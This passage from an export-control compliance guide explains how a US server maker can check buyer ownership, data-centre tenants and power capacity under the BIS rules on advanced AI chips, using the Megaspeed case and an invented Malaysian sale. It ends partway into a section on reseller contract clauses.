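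Older duties still apply, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes. An exporter that finds an Entity List company among the buyer's shareholders still has to ask whether the servers are really for that shareholder. The record-keeping rules in part 762 also continue to apply, as Crowell & Moring point out. For an order with deliveries after 10 January, it makes sense to calculate the ownership percentages now, while the buyer still has a reason to answer questions.

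### The Treasury's separate 50% rule

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains a list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and companies whose property it has blocked. The block also covers any company in which blocked parties together own 50% or more. Suspending the Affiliates Rule did not change this. A US exporter can't deal with such a company without permission from OFAC or an exemption in its rules, so a BIS licence alone would not be enough.

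BIS copied OFAC's test, so the two calculations work the same way, but they start from different lists. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a subsidiary of an Entity List company may pass both tests if OFAC has not blocked its owner. The ownership record should therefore show which lists the exporter checked for each owner. A note reading only "50% rule: passed" would not be enough to tell in January whether the buyer still passes.

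BIS also has its own controls on people and companies under some Treasury sanctions, in § 744.8 of the EAR. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, these controls apply only to the listed parties, not their subsidiaries. That could matter for a re-export between two foreign companies with no US person involved, but the US server maker in the invented sale has to follow OFAC's rule anyway.

### Building the ownership chart

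The exporter should first ask the buyer for a signed and dated chart of all its owners, up to the individuals, governments or publicly traded companies at the top. The chart needs to show each owner's percentage of shares and votes, however small, because small stakes can add up to 50%. If the end user is a different company from the buyer, the exporter needs a separate chart for it.

The exporter then gets an extract listing each company's current shareholders and directors directly from the official register. Annual accounts, stock-exchange filings and the company's own share register can fill gaps. Every link on the chart should have a source and a date, and the exporter should screen every owner and director under their current and former names.

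Suppose the Malaysian operator in the invented sale has the structure from the 19% example. The table shows what the exporter might have in early December.

| Link | Source | Date of the evidence | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian family owns 40% of the operator | Malaysian register extract | 1 December 2026 | None |
| A Singapore holding company owns 60% of the operator | The same extract | 1 December 2026 | None |
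| A listed Chinese firm owns 30% of the holding company | Singapore register extract and the firm's annual report | 2 December 2026 and 31 December 2025 | Does the firm have an agreement with other shareholders? |
| A second listed firm owns 19% | Singapore register extract | 2 December 2026 | Who bought any shares it sold? |
| The founder owns 41% | Singapore register extract and passport | 2 December 2026 | Does the founder hold the shares personally? |
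| A nominee company owns 10% | Singapore register extract | 2 December 2026 | Who is its client? |

The nominee in the last line could change the result. A nominee holds shares in its own name for a client, so the exporter should ask for the nominee agreement and count the stake as the client's. If the client is a listed party, listed ownership of the holding company rises from 49% to 59%, and the operator would come under the Affiliates Rule when the rule returns.

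BIS's guidelines on the rule do not explain how to count nominees, funds or trusts, so the exporter has to choose a cautious method and write it down. In an investment fund, outside investors may supply nearly all the money while a manager with a tiny stake makes the decisions, so the exporter should record the large investors for the ownership test and the manager for the headquarters and control questions. For a trust, the exporter should identify the trustee (who legally holds the shares), the person who set up the trust, the beneficiaries, and anyone who can replace the trustee. If a listed party appears in any of these roles, excluding the trust's shares from the count without legal advice would be unwise.

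The exporter doesn't have to trace every share if the untraced ones can't change the result of the ownership test. It can add all the unidentified stakes to the known listed stakes and see whether the total reaches 50%. If listed parties own 20% of a company and the owners of another 10% are unknown, listed parties own at most 30%. The company would pass the ownership test, though the unknown owners could still affect who controls it. This check covers only one level of ownership, so the exporter has to repeat it for every company above the buyer.

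If a gap could change the result, somebody has to make a decision and sign it. For the operator, the decision might read:

> 3 December 2026. We could not identify the client behind the nominee company that holds 10% of the Singapore holding company. We asked the operator on 26 November and the nominee on 30 November, but neither gave a name. Listed parties own 49% excluding this stake, so including it could bring their total to 59%. This sale already needs a BIS licence because the servers are going to Malaysia. We will describe the gap in the application and hold the servers until BIS replies.

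This follows what BIS asks for when the Affiliates Rule is in force. An applicant that cannot determine the ownership percentage must name the listed owners, describe its investigation and explain why it could not find the figure. An applicant that can must give the figure and the method. BIS expected the rule's Entity List and related changes to produce only 245 extra applications a year, so it presumably assumed that most exporters would resolve the question themselves or drop the sale.

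The ownership chart can go out of date before the servers ship. The exporter should get new company-register extracts shortly before each delivery, and a change-of-control clause in the contract can require the buyer to report a sale of its shares between checks.

### What company registers leave out

A register extract usually identifies the legal shareholder, who may be holding the shares for someone else. It won't normally show a private voting agreement, an option to buy the company for one dollar, or a lender's right to replace the directors. Filings can also be late, and in many countries the registrar records what a company submits without checking that it is true.

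Registers of beneficial owners were meant to help show who controls a company, but exporters often can't use them. Singapore companies must report their controllers to the government, which does not publish the information. Malaysia also restricts access. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ended the public's automatic right of access in 2022. Britain's register is open to anyone, but a company outside Britain normally won't appear on it.

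An exporter can ask the buyer for a certified copy of its beneficial-ownership record. This is better than an ownership chart without supporting documents because a buyer that lied would have to lie to its government too. Commercial databases can save time by collecting filings from several countries, but they can't reveal an owner that isn't named in any filing, and their ownership percentages may come from old accounts. The exporter's file should therefore include the original source for any ownership link that decides the result of the check.

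### Megaspeed as a hard case

Megaspeed International, the cloud company under police investigation in Singapore, bought large quantities of Nvidia hardware and rented out the computing power. Its business filings show that it began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of its shares. Both companies list the same two officers, director Tan Yong Pong and a company secretary, who are Singapore citizens. An exporter that checked only these filings would find a Singapore buyer with a Singapore parent, and no one on a restricted-party list.

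Megaspeed's earlier filings show Chinese ownership. According to the Chinese magazine Caixin, as summarised in UDN's *財新：Megaspeed崛起 源於中國對於高階算力需求* (2026), a Hong Kong-listed Chinese gaming group transferred Megaspeed in March 2023 to a firm owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le. About eight months later the shares passed to Swiftdata, which had a registered capital of S$50,000. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner on 14 November 2023.

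Caixin's unnamed sources say that Swiftdata's ownership did not reflect who was in charge, and that the investor Kang Wei controlled Megaspeed through a team in China. If they are right, the four tests give different answers. Nobody has reported that Kang was on a US list, so the listed-ownership test would have found nothing. The chain of shareholders led to Singapore. But Megaspeed's own headquarters could arguably have been in China, because its managers worked there, and this would have created a licence requirement. It is hard to be sure because the EAR does not define "headquarters".

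Sources give different dates for Alice Huang's departure from Megaspeed. Media reports say she stopped being managing director in November 2023, and Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025. Caixin reports that she lost control of Megaspeed and related Chinese companies during a power struggle that peaked in May 2026. These accounts can all be true if she kept some influence after giving up her title, but a director list would show only the 2023 change.

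Megaspeed's funding raises a separate question about control. Its largest customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion for computing capacity and took a pledge over some of their assets. The person added that such arrangements are common among data-centre customers. A large customer with a claim on the hardware may have a lot of influence over the buyer without owning it. Báo Mới's *Megaspeed tiếp tục là tâm điểm chú ý* reports that the short seller Culper Research has alleged that Alibaba-linked money reached Megaspeed through apparent shell companies. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so an exporter should treat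 their claims as leads to check.

The official record is narrower than the allegations.

| Subject | Official action or company filing | Allegation or reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed's shares | Caixin's sources say that Kang Wei controlled the company from China |
| Diversion to China | BIS cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies would divert chips | Megaspeed denies illegal transfers and says that it complies with US export controls |
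| Apex's role | BIS added Apex to the Entity List | Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says that Apex never diverted controlled chips |
| Alice Huang | Singapore's prime minister said that police investigated and released her | US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which calls the claim groundless |

BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that licence applications face a presumption of denial. A listing requires reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk, a much lower standard than proof that it diverted chips. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* noted on 9 November that no charges against Megaspeed were public.

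Reuters has since reported on internal documents that record 110 transactions for Nvidia equipment and computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026) says the news agency could not establish how many of these deals went ahead, who ended up using the hardware or whether the parties had the necessary licences. The total includes prepayments and loans, so it doesn't measure how much equipment Megaspeed received. The documents also don't confirm that any hardware reached China.

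Megaspeed's managers have promised to cooperate with the US government. According to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026), the company hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance with export controls. After the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the investigation there was still open, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

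A person with a close tie to someone at the buyer should not approve the buyer's ownership record.

In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. BIS did not list Megaspeed for another 17 months. During that time, a different seller could have screened the name against every public US list and found no match.

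That seller would have needed to notice other facts. Swiftdata was new, had little capital and had replaced an owner with Chinese connections. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, though those accounts would not have been available when the first orders came in. When the news agency AFP called the number on Megaspeed's website in November 2026, the person who answered did not know the company and said it was a residential line. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they justify asking who owned Swiftdata, whether that owner held the shares for someone else, where Megaspeed's managers worked and who was paying for the hardware. Without documents to support the answers, the seller should have declined the order or put the facts to BIS in a licence application.

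Screening now catches the seven companies BIS has listed, but it may miss their subsidiaries. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the Entity List does not automatically restrict an unlisted company that Megaspeed owns. If the rule returns in January, it will cover any foreign company in which the seven together hold 50% or more. It still won't cover Alibaba through Apex, because Alibaba is above Apex on the ownership chart and the rule extends only to companies below a listed one.

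There is also a dispute about which goods the listings cover. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire pointed out that the entries lack the usual footnote on foreign-made goods. BIS replied that it is now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed without a licence, wherever the chip was made. A Commerce Department official said other rules already gave BIS jurisdiction over AI chips shipped abroad. An exporter with an open order from one of the seven should stop the shipment, even if the servers come from a factory outside the United States.

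## Checking the data centre and its customers

Megaspeed rented out the hardware it bought, so its suppliers needed to know about its customers as well as its owners. The server maker in the invented sale likewise has to find out whether the Malaysian operator's building can run 128 AI servers, and who will use them. BIS's May 2025 guidance helps mostly with the first question, while the Remote Access Rule makes the second a legal test.

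### The May 2025 red flags

In that guidance, BIS listed 11 red flags and seven due-diligence steps. The steps apply to new customers and to companies that rent out computing power, especially outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. The table groups the red flags by what they test. It omits those on unlikely consignees and undisclosed headquarters because the exporter has already checked for them.

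| What the check tests | Red flags | Documents that answer them |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's history | It received no advanced chips before October 2022, or far more afterwards; it has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | Register extract with the date of incorporation, accounts, past invoices, dated copies of the website |
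| The address | It is a home, a virtual office, a law office or a shipping company; it matches or resembles a listed party's address; it is in a country that needs a licence; or nobody knows where the servers will go | Lease or land title, photographs, screening results for the address, end-user statement |
| The facility | The data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | Signed attestation, electricity contract, cooling design, floor plan |
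| The service | A company renting out computing power can't confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China | Tenant list and the company's checks on each tenant |

The history flags will catch many honest companies. The first applies to any cloud company founded since October 2022, and the second to almost any growing company that bought chips earlier. The founding date still matters, because demand moved from China to neighbouring countries once the controls began. For a young company, the seller should ask who founded it, who is paying for the hardware and what the founders did before. Older companies can also be a concern, since Megaspeed dates from 2015 and would have passed a check on its date of incorporation.

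Many data centres are shared buildings where dozens of companies rent space, so a listed party at the same street address as the operator may have no connection with it. The lease should show which hall or floor each of them occupies.

Two parts of the guidance are now too narrow. BIS suggests telling customers, before any business begins, that the chips need a licence for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The seller should add the five countries from the November rule to that list. The red flag on rented computing power mentions only users headquartered in China, but the new control covers all of Country Group D:5 and Macau.

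If the operator rents its space, the landlord should sign the part of the data centre's attestation that says the end user may operate there. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site themselves or have independent certified auditors confirm the attestation.

### Checking the power supply

A seller can check part of the attestation with arithmetic. Nvidia gives a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts for the DGX H200, its own server with eight H200 GPUs. The server maker should use the figure for its own model, but Nvidia's is adequate for the invented sale. The calculation below assumes that switches and storage add 10%, and that cooling and electrical losses add 40% to that total.

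| Step | Calculation | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers at maximum draw | 128 × 10.2 | 1,306 |
| With switches and storage | 1,305.6 × 1.1 | 1,436 |
| With cooling and losses | 1,436.2 × 1.4 | 2,011 |
| Spare capacity under the electricity contract | 2,500 − 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Shortfall | 2,011 − 1,200 | 811 |

Suppose the operator sends a contract that lets it draw up to 2,500 kilowatts, which would be enough if the new servers were the only load. The seller then asks for the last 12 electricity bills, which show that the operator's existing equipment already peaks at 1,300 kilowatts. The remaining 1,200 kilowatts would run only about 76 of the new servers at full load.

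A shortfall of this size needs an explanation, though it doesn't prove that the operator will send 52 servers elsewhere. The operator may be waiting for a new supply or planning to retire old machines. A small shortfall would mean less, because servers rarely all run at their maximum at once and the assumptions could easily be wrong by a tenth.

Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove. Four of these servers in one rack (a cabinet that holds several machines) produce about 41 kilowatts of heat. In a hall built for 15 kilowatts per rack, each rack could hold only one server, so the order would need 128 racks instead of 32. The floor plan should show which arrangement the operator plans to use.

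BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. On the assumptions above, 10 megawatts can power roughly 5,100 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 80 million. The new control on data centres begins at 12 million, which a site can exceed with about 1.5 megawatts. A seller that uses 10 megawatts as its threshold for asking about tenants will therefore miss many sites the control could cover.

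The power check helps identify a buyer with no real data centre, but a fully powered hall could still be rented entirely to Chinese companies. The seller has to check who the tenants are to find that out.

### How the data-centre control works

Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence if the exporter knows that covered hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for covered companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The covered items are those in ECCNs 3A090 (except 3A090.c) and 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology.

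The control applies to data centres in any foreign country. Its text does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States because nobody has exported the chips, National Law Review explains. A US company gets no special treatment for its data centres abroad, according to WilmerHale.

A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, while National Law Review gives 22. An operator should therefore screen its tenants against the EAR's current list and keep a dated copy of it.

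The word "for" covers tenants that train models for a Chinese company subject to the rule, take part in that training or provide models to the company, according to Holland & Knight. The last group is very broad. If a Swedish developer rents 800 H200s, trains a model for general sale and licenses it to a Chinese carmaker, all 800 might count. It is unclear how the seller should divide computing power that serves one Chinese customer and a thousand others.

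#### Counting the computing power

By National Law Review's calculation, 12 million TPP is 758 H200s, or 95 servers with eight each. Five of Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 racks, with 72 GPUs each, are enough to reach that total. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, but that figure covered shipments, while the new one covers access.

TPP measures processing speed, so the threshold seems to depend on how much hardware covered tenants can use at once. A Chinese company that rents 800 H200s for a week would exceed it, while one that rents 700 all year would not. The operator should therefore report each tenant's highest allocation, because a monthly average could hide a short period above the threshold.

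Two law firms describe the count differently. Katten advise operators to track computing power for each customer group, which suggests that each group has its own allowance. WilmerHale describe BIS as counting the access given to companies within the rule's scope, which suggests a single total. Until BIS settles this, it is safer to count the computing power of all covered tenants together.

The count also combines GPUs at different sites if the sites are "linked data centers". Suppose an operator has three sites, and Chinese tenants use 300 H200s at each. No site is near the threshold, but together the 900 GPUs have a TPP of about 14.2 million. If the sites work as a single pool, the control applies.

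Sites can count as linked through digital connections, without sharing a private cable. According to Morrison Foerster, linked sites share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data as a unified whole, but Katten's summary joins these activities with "or". An operator that only copies backups between sites might therefore meet Katten's version but not Morrison Foerster's. The best evidence of whether sites are linked is a network diagram and the settings of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

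#### The exclusion for recommender systems

Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system" doesn't need a licence under this control. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as online shops and social networks do. Its makers must have designed it only for that purpose, and the tenant must use it for nothing else. The exclusion doesn't cover anything that generates new text, images or software.

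A Chinese retailer could qualify for the exclusion if it uses 1,000 H200s to choose which shoes to show each visitor, but would lose it if it also used them to write product descriptions. A data centre operator can't easily see how a tenant uses the chips, because tenants normally control their own software. The operator therefore needs the tenant to sign a description of the workload and promise to report changes.

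The supplier must also file a report with BIS that includes the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. Katten warns that the preamble seems to conflict with the exclusion. According to the preamble, operators that serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. A supplier that wants to rely on the exclusion should first ask BIS to confirm that it is available.

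### What Note 3 requires from the seller

Under Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1), an exporter is presumed to have knowledge if its customer withholds tenant information. To show that it lacks knowledge, the exporter must obtain "sufficient information" about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give that information to BIS.

Independent evidence can rebut the presumption. For example, an operator that refuses to discuss its tenants might let an independent auditor examine its records, or a signed lease might show that one hospital group rents the whole building. A second letter from the operator repeating that it follows the law would not be new evidence.

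BIS wants the checks to cover direct and indirect ownership "or control" of each tenant by people or companies in Macau or Country Group D:5. This is wider than the headquarters test that decides whether a tenant counts towards the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS says this is to stop companies from avoiding the export control through restructurings and spin-offs. The passages the law firms quote give no minimum shareholding, so a tenant with a 10% Chinese investor belongs in the records, even though it probably doesn't count towards the threshold.

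A new data centre has no tenants to check, but its operator can still provide its screening procedure, any signed reservations and a list of the customers it is negotiating with. The control covers access that the site "will provide", so it can apply even if the site has no tenants on the shipping date. The operator could also promise to limit how many GPUs it rents to covered companies, and show how its scheduler enforces that limit.

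### Services that began before the rule

Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, that is, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This is the deadline for receiving the licence, so an operator that applies in February will probably be too late.

The 90 days are only for continuing an existing service. A supplier can't use them to send such a site more servers, because that already requires a licence. An operator that first crosses the threshold after the rule's publication can't use the period either. BIS treats its change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs permission, even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

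WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these 90-day licences would exempt an operator from. This matters because the chips are already in place, and continuing an existing service unchanged involves no shipment. BIS could still put pressure on an operator by refusing future hardware. The operator of an existing site with large Chinese tenants should have a licence or a pending application to show the seller, and the seller's evidence should include a copy.

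### Whether the 2023 control already applied

BIS also claims that the 2023 headquarters control, in § 744.23(a)(3), already covered some of these sites. BIS reads the control's phrase "for an entity" to include any covered company that is a data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power.

The control took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). Under BIS's interpretation, three years of sales to data centres in Southeast Asia may include violations that nobody recognised at the time.

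National Law Review calls this retroactive, and good evidence supports the objection. The 2023 text didn't mention remote use. A version BIS published in 2024 gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data-server provider located outside China. That company would receive the servers itself, whereas a tenant only logs in to them. BIS can answer that a rule can cover more than its one example, and that "for" must mean something more than "to".

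Critics also cite BIS's advice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS gave this advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, and concludes that US export controls did not bar remote access to such capacity before November 2026. But the advice was about the cloud company's service, which weakens the critics' argument, because a licence requirement for shipping a chip to Malaysia can depend on the purpose of the shipment without treating the later service as an export.

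BIS's May 2025 guidance is harder to reconcile with its new position. It includes a page on when chips used to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence, but that page relies on the controls for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence and doesn't mention § 744.23(a)(3). If BIS had believed that any site with a Chinese majority user already needed a licence, that page was the obvious place to say so. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the remote-access bill that BIS had supported, partly because many people saw a gap in the agency's authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

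An exporter facing a penalty for an old sale could argue that it had no fair notice. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995) and refused to let an agency fine a company under an interpretation the company could not reasonably have foreseen. The argument is much weaker for a sale today because BIS has published its interpretation. An exporter should apply both tests to new orders and take legal advice about old ones before disclosing anything.

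### Both tests at the invented site

The operator's 1,024 H200s have a combined TPP of 16,211,968. The table assumes the operator has no other computing hardware and shows what happens if it rents some of the H200s to tenants headquartered in China.

| Chinese-headquartered tenants | Combined TPP | More than 12,000,000 TPP? | One tenant above half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 400 GPUs | 6,332,800 | No | No |
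| One with 513 GPUs | 8,121,816 | No | Yes |
| Two unrelated companies with 400 GPUs each | 12,665,600 | Yes, if their shares count together | No |
| One with 758 GPUs | 12,000,656 | Yes | Yes |

A single tenant at this site reaches the older control first, at 513 GPUs rather than 758. An operator that knew only about the 12,000,000 threshold might rent 700 GPUs to one Chinese company and believe it was comfortably below the limit.

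The order reverses on a site with more than 24,000,000 TPP in total, because half of the site's TPP is then more than 12,000,000. With H200s, a single tenant meets both tests at 758 GPUs on a site with 1,514 or 1,515. On a site with 1,516 or more, it reaches the TPP threshold first. A Chinese tenant on a large campus could have thousands of GPUs and still have far less than half of the total.

BIS reads the older control as having no minimum size. If a small company has one server with eight GPUs and rents five of them to a Chinese firm, the Chinese firm is the primary user. The wording would allow BIS to pursue such a case, though it may never do so.

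It also matters which test applies, because BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case but normally refuses licences for hardware meant for Chinese-owned companies (a "presumption of denial"). The stricter policy would presumably apply to a Chinese tenant with 600 of this site's 1,024 GPUs. The same company could rent 2,000 GPUs on a campus with 10,000 and get a case-by-case review, even though it would have more than three times the computing power.

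The result of the 50% test depends on which chips the seller counts in the site's total. An operator could bring a tenant's share below half by counting old processors in another hall, or chips it has ordered but not installed. A careful seller would count only the advanced chips working on the date of the record, and give the result for each building as well as for the linked group.

### What the evidence pack contains

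The data centre should send its evidence as one dated set of documents, so the seller can compare them. A list of customer names is not enough. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that tenants may share hardware and that work may move between connected sites.

| Document | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Screening procedure | Which lists the operator checks, what it asks about ownership and control, who approves a tenant and when it checks again |
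| Tenant schedule | Each tenant's headquarters, ultimate parent, other owners or controllers in Macau or Group D:5, highest GPU allocation, contract dates and use |
| Intermediary statements | Whether a tenant resells computing power, or trains or supplies models for somebody else |
| Completed checks | The full records for a sample of tenants that the seller chooses, and for every tenant with a link to a covered country |
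| Calculation | Aggregate TPP for all covered tenants, and each one's share of the site |
| Network description | Which other sites share workloads or data with this one |
| Tenant contract | A ban on restricted use and unapproved resale, with rights to audit and suspend the tenant |
| Site documents | The attestation, electricity contract, recent bills and floor plan |
| Declaration | A director's signature, the date and a promise to report changes |

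The sample matters because an operator can have an excellent written procedure that nobody follows. If the operator chooses the examples, it will send its best ones.

Suppose the operator expects these tenants:

| Tenant | GPUs | Link to a covered country |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank | 256 | None |
| A Singapore AI developer | 384 | Trains models for a Chinese client |
| The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese retailer | 200 | Chinese ultimate parent |
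| Customers who rent by the hour | 184 | Unknown |

A search for Chinese-owned tenants would find only the 200 GPUs in the third row. The developer's 384 also count, unless it can show that only some of them serve the Chinese client. The total is then 584 GPUs with a TPP of 9,245,888, still below the threshold. But if covered companies rented all 184 remaining GPUs by the hour, the total would be 768 GPUs with a TPP of 12,158,976. The operator could prevent this by checking every hourly customer's headquarters and parent, and by limiting covered customers to 173 of those 184 GPUs at a time.

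The seller should also ask who the developer's Chinese client is. If it is the retailer, one Chinese group accounts for 584 GPUs, or 57% of the site, and BIS could regard it as the primary remote user. A reviewer would miss this without comparing the tenants' records.

### Protecting tenants' confidential information

An operator may have promised not to reveal its customers' names, and a tenant may not want a hardware supplier to know how much computing power it is buying. These ordinary commercial concerns don't remove the presumption in Note 3, so the parties need a way to share enough information to address it.

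One solution is to replace tenants' names with codes. The seller would receive a schedule showing, for example, that "Tenant 7" is headquartered in Japan, has no owners or controllers in a covered country and has 96 GPUs. An outside law firm or auditor would hold the list of names, check the entries against the operator's records, screen each name and sign a report for the seller. Its contract should let the seller obtain the full records if BIS asks for them.

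Note 3 calls for information about the data centre's checks and doesn't expressly require every tenant's name, so this arrangement may be enough. It is less suitable for a tenant that has a link to a covered country or takes a large part of the site. The seller needs those tenants' names to screen them itself and, in some sales, to complete a licence application or monthly report. The operator can limit access to a few compliance staff and exclude the sales team.

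New tenant contracts can solve much of the problem by including consent to share identity, ownership and usage records with suppliers, auditors and export-control authorities. Nobody needs to see the tenant's data or models. Existing tenants may refuse to sign an amendment, and the operator should tell the seller how many refused and how much hardware they use. At the invented site, unidentified tenants with a total of 40 GPUs couldn't change the result, but a total of 400 would make it uncertain.

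### Writing up a resolved red flag

The log entry should let someone who knows nothing about the sale see what was wrong and why the exporter went on. "Power query: customer says OK" doesn't do this. For the shortfall at the invented site, the entry might read:

> 4 December 2026: We raised a red flag because the site may not have enough power. The 128 servers need about 2,011 kW with cooling. The electricity contract allows 2,500 kW, but bills for the past 12 months show that the site already uses up to 1,300 kW. On 27 November we asked the operator how it would run the servers, and it sent a signed agreement for another 1,000 kW from 1 February 2027. On 2 December we called the electricity company on the number from its own website, and it confirmed the amount and date. Our engineer visited the hall on 3 December and saw space and cooling for all 32 racks. We decided that the explanation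 is consistent with the evidence. If BIS grants the licence, we will ship 72 servers first and hold the other 56 until the operator sends proof that the new supply is working. The compliance manager approved this decision. We have attached the contract, bills, agreement, call note and photographs.

The entry separates what the operator claimed from what the seller confirmed. It also gives a reason for splitting the delivery, since the site can run 72 servers now but not 128. If the new supply is late, whoever releases the second shipment will know to stop it.

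This entry resolves only the question about power. If the operator had also refused to identify the tenants who rent by the hour, that refusal would need its own entry and evidence, because evidence of a new electricity supply can't rebut the presumption about who is using the servers.

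## Writing export duties into reseller contracts

The server maker can check what the distributor and the operator have told it before shipment, but afterwards it depends on both companies to keep their word and report any changes. The EAR requires the maker to pass some information down the supply chain, but the maker needs a contract to compel a distributor to report a resale or admit an auditor.

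### What US law requires the seller to pass on

Section 750.7 of the EAR (BIS, *Part 750*) requires a licence applicant to tell the other parties named on the licence what it covers and which conditions apply to them. The licensee must give them those conditions in writing, a requirement that dates from BIS's *Revision of Licensee's Responsibility To Communicate License Conditions* (2004), and must get a written acknowledgment if the licence calls for one. Asking for an acknowledgment every time is sensible, because the distributor then can't claim that it never received the conditions.

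Forwarding the list of licence conditions to a distributor is not enough, because a recent licence may contain no ban on resale even though it doesn't authorise resale unless the applicant asked for it. Licences used to include a condition against resale without US permission, but BIS stopped adding it routinely because a licence authorises only the transaction described in the application. BIS stopped adding "stated end use and end user(s) only" in December 2014 for the same reason.

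In the invented sale, the maker's letter should describe the whole scope of the licence: 128 servers of a stated model and value, sold to the distributor, for the operator to use at a named address, until the licence expires (normally after four years). It should add that the distributor may not sell them to anyone else. (Under § 750.11, the total value may exceed the licensed value by up to 10%. Guides that give 25% are out of date.)

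Licence conditions lapse if the goods can later be exported without a licence, for example because BIS removes Malaysia from its list of five countries. Contractual promises normally continue, so the parties should agree in advance which ones would also end.

If the maker ships without a licence, as in the variant with the US cloud company's subsidiary, it must instead give the notice in § 744.24(e). Law firms describe the contents slightly differently. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the recipient must learn that restricted use above the 12 million threshold requires a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the items for that purpose must obtain it. National Law Review adds that the recipient must follow the EAR's know-your-customer guidance. This wording covers both accounts:

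> US export controls apply to these servers. Without a licence from BIS, you may not use them to give companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP if those companies or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (including China). This limit covers indirect access and computing power spread across linked data centres. Whoever uses or transfers the servers for this purpose must obtain the licence. You must also follow the "know your customer" guidance in the EAR.

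Legal 500 notes that the duty falls on re-exporters and transferors as well as exporters. A distributor that ships from stock without a licence to a US-owned user therefore has to give its own notice. But the notice gives the maker no rights against the recipient, so if the recipient ignores it, BIS can act but the maker can do little without a contract.

### The EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause

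The EU's sanctions against Russia require exporters to prohibit re-export to Russia in their contracts when they sell certain goods to most non-EU countries (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, 2014, Article 12g). Sales to a short list of partner countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the rule took effect on 20 March 2024 for contracts signed since 19 December 2023. The transition period for older contracts has ended.

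The clause covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", which Annex XL to the regulation lists by customs code. AI hardware can fall only in the last group. The list includes code 8542.31 (processors), which could cover a bare GPU, and code 8471.50 (processing units), which could cover a server sold without a screen or keyboard. An accelerator board may have a different code because customs authorities can treat it as a computer part. The exporter therefore needs the customs code for the exact product, because the ECCN doesn't determine whether the clause applies.

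The US server maker doesn't need this clause for its own export, but a German reseller does if it sells ten of the same servers to Malaysia under a listed code. The contract must provide "adequate remedies" for a breach, and the exporter must report a buyer's breach to its national authority. The European Commission (2024) tells exporters not to sell to a non-EU buyer that refuses the clause. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission has since updated its guidance, so exporters should review any clause they copied in early 2024.

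ASUS's *Export Control and Sanctions Compliance Appendix* lets the buyer deal with an EU sanctions clause and an end-user certification in one document. But the sanctions clause's promise not to send servers to Russia does not prohibit sending them to China.

### Clauses on who receives the servers

The model clauses below are starting points for a lawyer. "Supplier" means the server maker and "Distributor" means the company in Singapore.

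The contract should first require the distributor to name the end user before shipment:

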